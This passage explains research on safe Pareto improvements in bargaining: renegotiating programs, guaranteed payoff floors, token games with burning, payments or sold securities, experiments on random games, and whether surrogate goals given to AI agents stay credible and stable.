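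Row would refuse to renegotiate if she thought enough opponents would violate the condition. Suppose some programs swerve against a plain daring program but dare against any program that renegotiates, and don't renegotiate themselves. Renegotiating against these programs lowers Row's payoff from 2 to −3, a loss of 5. It gains her 4 against the 15% of opponents who would accept both swerving, or 0.6 on average. She should therefore refuse if she thinks she has more than a 12% chance of meeting an opponent who punishes her for renegotiating.

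Column has no obvious reason to submit such a program, because Row's program is as tough on him as her default would have been, so daring gets him −3 instead of 0. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé consider this kind of punishment implausible for that reason. But the agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a way it could happen. Column may fear that an opponent could exploit him if his program responded to every detail of hers, so he might make it respond only to something crude, such as whether she uses SPIs at all. If he thinks people who use SPIs are soft, his program will dare against Row without checking whether she is.

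Column might also choose a more aggressive default because he expects renegotiation to make a crash less harmful. This worry is separate from punishment because it can arise even if he is willing to renegotiate.

### Disagreement over which improvement to use

Renegotiation works only if both lists give the same replacement, and the players may want different ones. Row most wants to replace a crash with Column swerving alone, while Column most wants Row to swerve alone. Both drivers prefer either replacement to crashing, but if each insists on their own favorite, they crash anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

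In one example, the Demand Game gives each country a second way to send an unarmed leader. It works like the first, except that Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if both countries choose it. The parliaments can now replace war with either this outcome or the original result of two unarmed claims. Aliceland prefers the annexation, while Bobbesia prefers the original result.

A player may not know which SPI to prefer. One might do the most to improve the outcome in which both countries invade, while another does the most to improve the other three. To compare them, the parliaments would need to know how likely each outcome is, and they turned to SPIs because they didn't know that.

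Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the difficulty but argue that players can benefit from SPIs without solving it. A parliament could instruct its commission to accept any SPI that the other side demands, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. Even if Aliceland then took the desert whenever there would have been a war, Bobbesia would be better off than if it had fought. In a symmetric game, a symmetric SPI may also stand out as the natural choice.

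The compliant instruction has drawbacks. A parliament that expects the other to comply will demand the SPI it likes best, and if both parliaments submit the compliant instruction, neither proposes anything.

### A floor under failed bargains

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution that doesn't require either side to comply. Each program names a set of replacements it will accept, instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

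The players have to use the same rule, but they have little reason to fight over which one. A player who dislikes what a rule would pick can name a smaller set, so the players can reach the same outcomes under any rule. Choosing a rule has been compared to agreeing on a programming language.

What they can guarantee in this way is a minimum payoff for each player. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The floor for player i is the lowest payoff that i gets in any efficient outcome:

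floorᵢ = min uᵢ(a), taken over all efficient outcomes a.

The pair of floors is called the Pareto meet minimum. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are the two in which one driver dares and the other swerves, the one in which both swerve, and lotteries among these. Each driver's floor is 0, because the worst of these outcomes for a driver is to swerve while the other dares, which gives a payoff of 0.

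Suppose the default programs would crash, and that Row will accept only the outcome that gives her 2 and Column 0, while Column will accept only the reverse, so their sets of acceptable outcomes don't overlap. Row now adds every outcome that gives Column exactly 0 and herself at least 0, and Column does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome in both sets gives each player 0.

No single outcome in Chicken does this, so the players need a lottery in which both swerve three times in four and crash one time in four. Both would rather swerve every time, but neither has agreed to let the other get a payoff above 0.

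Row has a reason not to be more generous. Column might have accepted the outcome that gives her 2 and him 0. If she also accepts the outcome where both swerve, he can remove the first outcome from his set and get 1, lowering her payoff from 2 to 1. The outcomes she adds after a crash never give him more than 0, so they give him no reason to remove an outcome that already gives him 0.

She also needs to look at his program before she adds anything. Suppose it would have accepted a lottery in which he swerves while she dares two times in three and they crash the third time. She would average 1/3 and he would average −1. If she offered 0 for each to everybody, the shared rule might pick that instead and she would lose 1/3. So she starts from whatever outcome a the programs would otherwise have reached, and adds only outcomes in which

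Column gets exactly max(floor, his payoff in a), and Row gets at least max(floor, her payoff in a).

In this case, she accepts outcomes that give him 0 and her at least 1/3.

The theorem says that Row does at least as well with the enlarged set as with the original, whatever program she started with, and that if both players enlarge their sets in this way, both get at least the floor. It has several conditions:

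- The players can use joint lotteries, so the outcomes they need are available.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the shared rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is not worse for either.
- Each player is certain that a program which never renegotiates will treat theirs no differently from its default.
- Each player is certain that the other will respond to the enlarged set, if at all, only by accepting some of the added outcomes as well.
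- Players who expect the same payoff either way choose the larger set.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 1994 that players who talk before a game are guaranteed at least this floor if each knows the other's strategy, but can get less if their expectations may be wrong. The newer theorem holds even if players are wrong about which program the other will submit, as long as they are right that nobody will punish them.

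### How much the floor is worth

With the floor, players who insist on different improvements no longer fall back to the original conflict, which is the worst result of the selection problem. How much this helps depends on the game.

| Game | Payoffs if bargaining fails | Floor | Highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −3, −3 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| Demand Game | −3, −3 | −5, −5 | 2 |

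In Chicken, a crash leaves the drivers with a total of −6 instead of a possible 2. The floor recovers six of those eight lost points. In the Scheduling Game, it recovers two of the four lost points, and the principals can reach it by meeting in Slot 3.

In the full Demand Game, when one country overruns the other, the winner gets 5 and the loser gets −5. This outcome is efficient because any alternative would be worse for the winner. The floor is therefore −5, which is worse than war, so it doesn't protect either country from war. If the countries could choose only between Invade and Defend, they would be playing Chicken, and the floor would be 0.

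In the forum post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues explain the result less formally and apply it to mutually assured destruction. In this case, the floor prevents annihilation if both parties would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. There is no such guarantee for parties who consider some demands worse than war.

Players may do better than the floor, but this isn't guaranteed. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that in any bargaining problem, where the players can't all get their best outcome at once, players can hold beliefs that satisfy the theorem's conditions and still end up arbitrarily close to the floor. This remains true even if their programs renegotiate over any fixed number of rounds and both players gain in every round.

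In Chicken, for instance, Row may expect Column to become more generous each round until he accepts an outcome that gives her almost 2. So she has no reason to offer him much, and she raises the most she will let him have by only 0.001 per round. Column expects this of Row too and does the same. After ten rounds, each has at most 0.01.

### A weakness in the argument for the floor

Macé and colleagues' post originally called the assumptions about beliefs "mild". In a July 2026 revision, they call the assumptions "arguably strong" and no longer claim that the result places few requirements on players' beliefs. They credit the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing out a weakness in their argument that nobody would punish a player for offering the floor. The agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk also says that the algorithm should be reworked, because it offers the floor unconditionally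 and so invites exploitation.

Suppose that after a crash, Row will probably accept only the outcome that gives her 2 and Column 0. Column can agree and get 0, or hold out for the reverse, which would give him 2. If Row doesn't offer the floor, holding out leads to a crash unless she gives way, so it is worthwhile only if he thinks there is more than a 60% chance that she will. If she offers the floor and his program accepts it too, he gets 0 even when she doesn't give way, so holding out can't leave him worse off than agreeing. But if he holds out and she doesn't give way, she gets 0 instead of the 2 she might have had.

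The original argument assumed that Column's set was fixed, in which case Row's additions could not make her worse off. But Column chooses his set knowing that Row may offer the floor, which gives him a reason to choose a more demanding set. The theorem is still valid because it assumes Row is certain he won't do this, but the criticism weakens the case that a sensible player could be certain of it.

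Macé and colleagues propose that Row should offer the floor only to programs that don't become more demanding because of the offer. Column would then lose the floor by holding out, and the original risk of a crash would deter him again. They call this repair promising but are not very confident that it works. The problem doesn't affect the simpler result that a player prefers some form of renegotiation to none, because that result doesn't rely on offering the floor.

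Both results also assume that players know each other's payoffs and commit at the same time, and that neither treats their own choice of program as evidence about the other's. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still hold if one side commits first, but this needs further checking.

Each player must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that never arise. Row needs to know, for example, that Column's program would have made the same demands if she had refused to renegotiate. One question in the agenda is whether surrogate goals could make this easier. If Column gave an AI agent a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, Row might only have to check that the agent really had the goal.

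## Which games allow safe improvements, and with which commitments

The Demand Game happened to contain a harmless copy of Aliceland and Bobbesia's dispute. Many games contain no such copy, and in a large game one may be hard to find. Whether a safe improvement is possible also depends largely on what the players can credibly promise. For instance, a country can show that it has raised no army, but it can hardly prove what its commission wants.

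### Searching for a harmless copy

Suppose the principals can tell their representatives to want anything. To find a safe improvement, they remove the strictly dominated actions from the game and look for a replacement for each remaining action. Each of a player's actions needs a different replacement, and every combination of replacements must give every principal at least as much as the combination it replaces. In the Demand Game, Claim replaces Invade and Yield replaces Defend. The real payoffs of the replacements don't have to keep the proportions of the original payoffs, because the principals can make their representatives value the new outcomes like the old ones.

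Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed set of replacements is quick to check. But no known method finds a working set whenever one exists in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size), and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many games are much easier. In the Demand Game, each country can replace its two remaining actions in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, so there are only 144 combinations. If each player has 20 actions and 10 of them survive the removal of dominated ones, there are about 4.5 × 10²³ combinations. But if each player has 100 actions and only two survive, there are fewer than 100 million, and a computer can check them one by one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld used a standard depth-first search on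 random games with up to nine actions per player, and it was fast enough. Their main experiment covered 350,000 games and took about 17 hours on a laptop. The search is hardest in large games where many actions survive. In such games the principals may also be unable to compare all the SPIs, because there can be exponentially many.

### Inferring improvements from constraints

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies how to check that one game is better than another, which is a different problem from finding a better game. It considers someone who must choose a game from a list for other people to play, such as an official choosing between sets of auction rules.

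Each game can be treated as a variable whose value is the outcome the players would reach. Each outcome correspondence constrains two of these variables by limiting which outcomes of one game can go with which outcomes of the other. Computer scientists call such a collection of variables and constraints a binary constraint structure. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good under every combination of outcomes that satisfies all the constraints. "Good" can mean whatever the official cares about, so the improvement doesn't have to suit every player.

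For example, suppose a version of Chicken has an extra action that is strictly dominated. Removing that action gives ordinary Chicken. Doubling every payoff in ordinary Chicken and adding 4 then raises the earlier payoffs of −3, 0, 1 and 2 to −2, 4, 6 and 8. Under the assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games, players act in corresponding ways in all three games, so the game with the higher payoffs is a safe improvement on the original, regardless of who swerves.

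If the official may assume arbitrary links between games, deciding whether one game on the list is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single permitted pattern of play that leaves a player worse off shows that a game is not a safe improvement, but confirming that it is one requires ruling out every such pattern. The proof uses games with several efficient equilibria and links between them that the payoffs alone do not suggest. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that focal points might justify such links.

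With more ordinary assumptions, the problem is much easier. Repeatedly applying a few simple rules finds every conclusion that follows and takes only polynomial time. The main rules are to chain two correspondences, reverse a correspondence, and combine two correspondences between the same pair of games by keeping only what both allow.

This works if the constraints are max-closed, meaning that the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that, whenever a constraint allows x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂, it also allows the higher-ranked of x₁ and x₂ with the higher-ranked of y₁ and y₂. The two usual assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games satisfy this condition. So does the assumption that players reach a Nash equilibrium without randomising, though Oesterheld and Conitzer find that assumption questionable when there are several equilibria.

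They also suggest a new assumption about games in which one action becomes more attractive. Each cell below shows the payoffs before and after a change.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 8, 8 → 9, 8 | 0, 4 → 1, 3 |
| **Low** | 4, 0 → 4, 1 | 7, 7 → 7, 7 |

The change gives both players more reason to choose High, so one might assume that a player who would have chosen High before still does, while a player who would have chosen Low may or may not switch. This assumption is max-closed too, but it doesn't make the new game a safe improvement. If both players would have chosen Low and only the column player switches, their payoffs fall from 7 each to 4 and 1.

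These results are compatible with earlier work showing that SPIs are hard to find. Principals who can write any utility function have infinitely many games to choose from, and finding the right one is hard. The 2025 paper also assumes the correspondences are known, but in practice someone may first have to work out whether two large games are isomorphic.

### Promises that anyone can check

An instruction about preferences is hard to enforce. Suppose Aliceland secretly tells its commission to go by the real payoffs in the game with unarmed leaders. The commission will then always claim the desert, but Bobbesia sees only the claim, which an honest commission might also have made. To detect the cheating, Bobbesia would have to inspect how the commission reached its decision, which may be possible with software but is hardly possible with people.

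Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study "ex post verifiable" commitments, where anyone who watches the game can tell whether a player has broken them. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation can enforce such commitments. The players don't need representatives, since nobody's preferences have to change.

The simplest such commitment is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, a lawyer negotiates a contract with a client. Each can make low, medium or high demands. The lawyer can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and the client can insist on a simple contract to limit the damage, although simple contracts are less flexible. By default the lawyer adds loopholes and the client insists on simplicity. If the lawyer promises not to use loopholes, the client can accept a flexible contract, and the payoffs change as follows, with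 the lawyer choosing the row:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **High** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Both gain exactly 1 in every case, so the bargaining over demands should go as it would have gone anyway. But in the published payoffs, once the loopholes are gone, the client gets the same from a simple contract as from a flexible one. If the client still insisted on a simple contract, the lawyer would end up with 1 less than by default. The argument works only if the client gets at least a little more from a flexible contract.

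Disarmament doesn't change any payoffs, so it can be an SPI only if the remaining outcomes already have the right proportions. Deciding whether a game has any disarmament that would be an SPI is NP-complete, even if only one of two players can disarm. Checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. No polynomial-time method is known for that problem, although most researchers think it is easier than the NP-complete ones.

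### Token games

In a token game, the players first commit to what they will do in the real game after each possible result, then settle their dispute with symbolic moves. They might write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. If the result calls for a lottery, they can toss a coin in front of everyone.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* illustrates this with two countries whose shared seaway has become navigable because its ice melted. Each country can claim the full seaway, including the other's waters, or just the disputed part, and can either back up its claim with its navy or merely announce it.

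| | Full, announce | Full, navy | Part, announce | Part, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full, announce** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Full, navy** | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Part, announce** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Part, navy** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

A country that claims the full seaway alone suffers from international outrage, so both full claims are strictly dominated. This leaves the four cells in the bottom right, a version of Chicken in which both countries may expect to get 5. No single agreement can give both of them that much, because no outcome has a total payoff above 7. Instead, they can play for these payoffs:

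| | Token announce | Token navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Token announce** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Token navy** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v from the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2, so the games are isomorphic, and no country does worse in any cell. The extra value comes from the dominated actions. For instance, to produce payoffs of 5 and 2, both countries claim the full seaway and draw lots to decide who may send a navy. The country that won the token game has a two-thirds chance of being chosen, so it averages ⅔ × 8 − ⅓ × 1 = 5, while the other averages 2. After a token clash, a coin toss decides between a real clash at −10 each and two peaceful announcements at 2 each, so each country averages −4.

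A token clash has to hurt the players because token players, unlike the commissions in the Demand Game, fear only what actually happens to them. If the clash were harmless, the game would no longer be isomorphic to the original. The players don't have to prove anything about preferences, but they have to keep part of the conflict.

Whether a suitable token game exists depends on which of the surviving outcomes are efficient when compared with every outcome and lottery in the full game. An efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs, because raising one player's would lower the other's. Each player's payoffs must also change by a formula of the form mv + b, which describes a straight line. If two payoffs on a line stay where they are, the whole line does. In a game with two players and at least two different pairs of surviving payoffs, this leads to the following rules:

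- If no surviving outcome is efficient, a token SPI exists.
- If the efficient outcomes among them have at least two different pairs of payoffs, none exists.
- If there is only one efficient pair and it gives each player their highest or lowest surviving payoff, a token SPI exists.
- If that pair lies between the extremes for both players, none exists.
- If it lies between the extremes for just one player, only the other player can gain. An SPI then exists only if a lottery can raise the other player's payoff, without changing the first player's, in every surviving outcome where the other player doesn't already get the efficient pair's payoff.

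The Demand Game fails this test. Its efficient outcomes include one that gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0 and another that gives the reverse, so it has no token SPI, although changing the commissions' preferences produces an SPI.

Token SPIs are much easier to find than SPIs based on changed preferences. A computer can decide in polynomial time whether a token SPI exists, for any number of players. If the players must assign a single outcome, rather than a lottery, to each token result, the known method still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. It tries new values for a few payoffs, since two different payoffs per player determine the formula. With many players the problem can become NP-complete, depending on how compactly the game's payoffs are written.

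### Revealing what one would have done

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers players who can reveal how they would have played by default and commit to a rule that translates this into a different action. For example, a player may have announced that they will follow the advice of a forthcoming research paper. In the Complicated Temptation Game, Owner 1 could promise not to steal and to work on whichever project its robot would have chosen if it had been stealing.

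If only one player can make such a commitment, deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-hard. If all the players can, the decision is easy, because an SPI exists whenever at least one surviving outcome is inefficient. The players can agree to replace that outcome with a better one and leave the others unchanged. For example, two drivers could agree to swerve if they would otherwise have crashed, much like the renegotiating programs described earlier. They don't need to assume anything about how people play isomorphic games, because the rule determines the result.

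But Sauerberg and Oesterheld call it a strong assumption that players can reveal their defaults. Each driver would like to claim they were going to dare, so their defaults have to be settled and visible without the agreement influencing them.

### Burning utility and paying each other

In their follow-up paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give token players more ways to adjust the results, including burning utility (destroying something they value) and paying each other. Their opening example of what this can achieve is Chicken with Concede, in which the second driver, who chooses the column, has an extra action that leaves the first driver with a payoff of 8.

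| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so conceding is strictly dominated. But it produces a total payoff of 8, compared with 6 for the best of the other outcomes, and the drivers can share this total if they can pay each other. With payments, they can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

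| What the drivers do | Original payoffs | Tokens with burning | Tokens with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −9, −5 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 2.14 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3.57 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver plays the token for Dare and the second plays the token for Swerve, the first dares and the second swerves in the real game, for payoffs of 8 and 0. The first then pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. The payment is 4 if both play the token for Swerve, and 5 if only the second plays the token for Dare. If both play the token for Dare, they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which is worth −2 to each.

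If they treat both drivers alike, they can't make the clash any milder than −2. When only one driver dares, the new payoffs are 5m + b and m + b. These can't add up to more than 8, so b is at most 4 − 3m. The driver who dares must still get at least 5, so 5m + b ≥ 5. Together, these two limits mean that m is at least 0.5. A clash is worth −9m + b, which is at most 4 − 12m and therefore at most −2.

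Without payments or burning, this game has no token SPI. The outcome in which only the second driver dares is efficient, so its payoffs of 1 and 5 can't change. The first driver's payoff of 1 lies between −9 and 5, so none of that driver's other payoffs can change either. The second driver's payoffs can't improve, because the first driver must still get −9 from a clash, and only a certain crash does that, which also gives the second driver −9.

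Burning removes this obstacle. After a token clash, the drivers can hold a lottery that is worth −5 to each and has a two-thirds chance of a crash, and the first driver then burns 4. This leaves the first driver exactly as badly off as a crash would, and the second driver better off by 4. The burning preserves the first driver's fear of a clash, without which the two games would no longer be isomorphic.

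With two players, burning allows a token SPI that preserves the structure of the dispute in two situations:

- No surviving outcome is efficient.
- There is exactly one efficient pair of payoffs among the surviving outcomes. It gives at least one player their highest surviving payoff, and that player could also have got less.

If plain tokens don't work, burning can help only one of the two players.

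With payments, only the total payoff matters. An SPI that preserves the structure of the dispute exists if no surviving outcome reaches the highest total in the full game. If some surviving outcomes do, such an SPI requires one player to get the same payoff in all of them. This must be that player's highest or lowest surviving payoff, and the player must have at least one other surviving payoff. Linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method, can find the best SPI with either burning or payments. The players can choose what to optimise, such as the worst-off player's average gain.

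Payments can help even when no action is dominated. Another example in the paper removes Concede from Chicken with Concede and gives the first driver 6 instead of 5 for daring against a driver who swerves. The drivers can raise the first driver's other payoffs from −9, 1 and 3 to −6, 2 and 3.6 without changing any of the second driver's payoffs. The second driver therefore gains nothing, and the first driver can't share the gain by paying a fixed fee, because a fee of 0.1 would reduce the 6 to 5.9.

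All this assumes that the players can pay each other any amount, that no value is lost in the transfer, and that one unit is always worth the same to whoever receives it. These are strong assumptions for a territorial dispute or a war.

### Selling a security to an outsider

Payments can't improve the Demand Game. Three of its four surviving outcomes reach the highest total payoff, 2, but divide it differently between the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside bettor for cases like this.

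The parliaments would play a token version of the choice between Invade and Defend. Whatever the result, both countries would actually defend, which gives each of them 1. They would then make payments to give each country its payoff from the corresponding outcome in the original game. After a token war, each country would pay out 4 and be left with −3. The money would go to whoever holds a security that the parliaments sold beforehand, which pays 8 after a token war and nothing otherwise.

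If a bettor thinks the chance of war is one in sixteen, the security is worth 0.5. Selling it at that price gives each country an extra 0.25 whatever happens. If the bettor is right about the chance of each outcome, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, which is as good as always getting the highest total. The parliaments don't have to estimate any probabilities. The security works like insurance in reverse, since the countries receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly.

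The sale must not affect how the countries play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three further assumptions:

- The players make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely.
- The bettor can't influence play. A bettor who held this security would profit from a token war.
- The players don't learn anything about each other's plans from the price. They could ensure this by having someone else hold the money until they have played.

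An SPI then exists for almost any game, provided that some bettor thinks every surviving outcome is possible and will pay something for a security that might pay out. The exceptions are games where all surviving outcomes have the same total payoff and no eliminated outcome has a higher one. If nobody wants to assign probabilities, two groups in unrelated disputes can swap securities. Each group then receives a payment whenever the other's token game turns out badly, so neither loses by the swap.

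### How often random games allow an SPI

To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games at each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and removed strictly dominated actions. They then looked for the SPI with the largest average gain in total payoff, treating all surviving outcomes as equally likely. They excluded outside bettors because the theory already gives a strong result for them.

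The mean gains below count a game without an SPI as zero. The last column divides them by the share of games with an SPI, which gives the mean gain in those games. For comparison, the two payoffs in a random outcome add up to 1 on average.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Mean gain, all games | Mean gain, games with an SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0.58 |
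| One fixed outcome or lottery, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Changed utility functions | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| Changed utility functions, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0.44 |
| Tokens | 9.0% | 0.046 | 0.51 |
| Tokens, with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 0.46 |
| Tokens, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 0.33 |

The first row is a baseline in which the players agree on a single result that is at least as good for both as anything that could otherwise have happened, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any game that allows this also allows a token SPI, because the players can move every outcome slightly towards the agreed one. So in about five in six of the games that tokens improved, an ordinary contract would have been enough. Changing utility functions did slightly worse than the baseline, partly because the replacements had to be single outcomes instead of lotteries.

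Adding payments to tokens makes a big difference, but usually for only one player. In 33% of all games, or 71% of those in which this method worked, every SPI with tokens and payments strictly helped just one player. Both players could gain in about 13% of all games. In a random game, a single outcome has the highest total payoff. If that outcome remains after dominated actions are removed, its payoffs can't change, and often only one player's payoffs from other outcomes can rise. The other player has no reason to block a one-sided SPI, but may still resent gaining nothing.

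The results also depend on which actions the players can rule out. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that do worse than some random mixture of others, the share of games with an SPI rose from 6.4% to 8.5% for changed utility functions, from 9.0% to 13.5% for plain tokens, and from 46.3% to 51.6% for tokens with payments. Drawing payoffs from a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution gave similar results overall.

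### How hard it is to choose between SPIs

The same experiment measured how much the players would disagree about which SPI to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated this choice as a bargaining problem in which the players fall back on the original game if they can't agree.

| Method | Both players prefer the same SPI | They prefer different SPIs | A player's share of their best gain under the other's favourite | Share under the Nash bargaining solution |
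|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed utility functions | 6.2% of games | 0.2% of games | 46% | 82% |
| Changed utility functions, with payments | 4.7% | 7.4% | 7% | 54% |
| Tokens | 4.9% | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Tokens, with burning | 4.9% | 3.2% | 14% | 68% |
| Tokens, with payments | 4.9% | 8.4% | 9% | 62% |

The last two columns cover only the games in which the players prefer different SPIs. With changed utility functions, the players almost always want the same SPI. When they don't, each player still gets nearly half of their best possible gain under the other's favourite. Payments create many more opportunities for an SPI, but they also make the disagreement much worse, because they let the players transfer gains from one to the other.

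These figures probably understate the difficulty. They assume that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other and consider every surviving outcome equally likely. Real players' expectations would differ, and they would have reasons to hide them.

### What random payoffs can't tell us about real conflicts

The experiment fairly compares different commitments on the same games, but its percentages don't measure how often real conflicts allow an SPI. Its payoffs are independent and random, so they have no built-in conflict of interest. When two countries divide a fixed prize, one country's gain is the other's loss, and many outcomes are efficient. Those outcomes may also all have the same total payoff, as three of the surviving outcomes do in the Demand Game, where tokens fail even with payments. Random draws from a continuous range almost never produce such ties, so 46% is probably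 too high for disputes of this kind.

The 6.4% figure for changed utility functions may be too low, because it comes from random tables, which contain a harmless copy of a dispute only by chance. Real players can create one. For example, Bob can choose a surrogate threat that suits both him and Alice, instead of hoping that burning banknotes is already among her options.

The size of the games also matters, because larger random games less often contain strictly dominated actions. This is partly why Sauerberg and Oesterheld stopped at 9 × 9. Plain tokens and changed utility functions rely on such actions for better outcomes that the players would otherwise have ignored. Real decisions involve far more than nine options, but people don't treat the payoffs as random, and many of the options are obviously bad.

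## Whether a surrogate goal stays credible and survives reflection

A surrogate goal helps Bob only if Alice believes that his agent has it and if the agent keeps it. The goal can also backfire if Bob bargains harder because he feels safe. These problems need separate answers, because even if Alice could read all of the agent's code, she might not know whether the agent would later rewrite it, or whether Bob picked an unusually stubborn agent because he had less to lose.

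### Convincing the threatener

Since only Alice's beliefs affect which threat she makes, Baumann considers whether a target could pretend to have a new goal. If Bob pretended and Alice believed him, she would threaten to burn $100, the agent would refuse, and Bob would lose nothing. With a genuine surrogate goal, he would lose $105 on average. If she saw through the pretence, she would threaten to run the advertisements, and he would lose $195 on average. Bob would therefore do better to pretend if his chance of fooling her were above 46%, even if a genuine goal were certain to convince her. Alice can make the same calculation, which gives her a reason to doubt him even when his surrogate goal is genuine.

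A little doubt about whether the surrogate goal is genuine can make Alice return to the advertising threat. Suppose the agent gives in to the burning threat 70% of the time if its goal is genuine and never if the goal is fake. If Alice is 95% sure that the goal is genuine, threatening to burn $100 is worth $66.25 to her, while the advertising threat is still worth $75. DiGiovanni proposes making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. The last column shows the most that a fire could cost Alice before she preferred the advertising threat.

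| How sure Alice is that the goal is genuine | Worth of threatening to burn $100 | Most that the fire can cost her |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $75 | $100 |
| 95% | $66.25 | $74 |
| 90% | $57.50 | $53 |
| 80% | $40 | $20 |
| 70% | $22.50 | Even a free fire would not tempt her |

At 90%, the agent would have to fear a $53 fire as much as $100 worth of advertisements. Threatening Bob would then be worth $89 to anyone who had no doubts about the goal, so more people might try it.

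Baumann also argues that an agent that already has a surrogate goal would rather keep it secret, because the news could invite threats, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. But Alice would learn only Bob's plans from an announcement. She would learn more by running a faithful simulation of him, which Baumann thinks may become possible with advanced AI. Players who can't prove what they want can use the token games of Sauerberg and Oesterheld, where a clash does real harm.

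### The argument that the goal will not last

Suppose Alice has inspected the agent and found the goal. She may still doubt that it will last, for the following reasons:

1. The agent has the surrogate goal only because of its effect on people who make threats.
2. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, ignoring her costs Bob nothing.
3. An agent that thinks this through will therefore drop the goal or ignore the threat.
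4. Alice foresees this and threatens to run the advertisements instead.

Yudkowsky raises a similar objection to his own honeypot, which is that an AI would leave the added dislike out of any successor it built. Whether the argument works depends on whether the agent really hates the fire or cares only about Bob's interests but follows a policy of responding to the fire as if it hated it. Such a policy is the narrower change that DiGiovanni describes.

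The first premise is true of both agents, but for the agent with the genuine goal it only explains why Bob wanted it to have the goal. The second premise is about Bob's losses. An agent that hates the fire counts it as a $300 loss of its own, so it has no wish to ignore the threat. The third premise therefore applies directly only to the agent with the policy. The two agents face different temptations at different times:

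| Moment | Agent that hates the fire | Agent that only follows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any threat | Would rather Alice threatened something else | Wants to keep the policy, because it protects Bob |
| After Alice threatens to burn money | Wants to prevent the fire | Could save Bob $150 by refusing |
| When it can change itself | May replace the goal with a new surrogate | Wants to bind itself before a threat and release itself afterwards |
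| When it builds a successor | May leave the goal out or choose another | Wants the successor to follow the policy, if threateners can see that it does |

### An agent that only acts as if it cared

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar difficulty in his toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you qualify, you will get the money before the afternoon and can keep it even if you don't drink. Kavka argued that you would struggle to earn the million, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect to have no reason to do.

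The agent with the policy is in much the same position. Bob benefits when Alice chooses the harmless threat, which she does because she expects the agent to take it seriously. Only after she has chosen does the agent have to pay her $150 to prevent a harmless fire. If the agent decides afresh at that point, it will refuse, and if Alice knows this, she will not choose the harmless threat.

Kavka's rules exclude tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would give you a reason to drink. The developers of an AI system can use such tricks. They could give the agent a real hatred of the fire, or stop it from departing from its policy. Baumann also suggests an agent that uses updateless decision theory, which works out which policy would have been best overall and follows it, even when a particular step no longer benefits it. This agent would drink the toxin, and it would take threats against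 the surrogate seriously without changing its values. Baumann thinks this may be a cleaner way to understand surrogate goals. But Alice would still have to verify that the agent reasons like this and will continue to do so. DiGiovanni treats the decision to follow this theory as itself a commitment.

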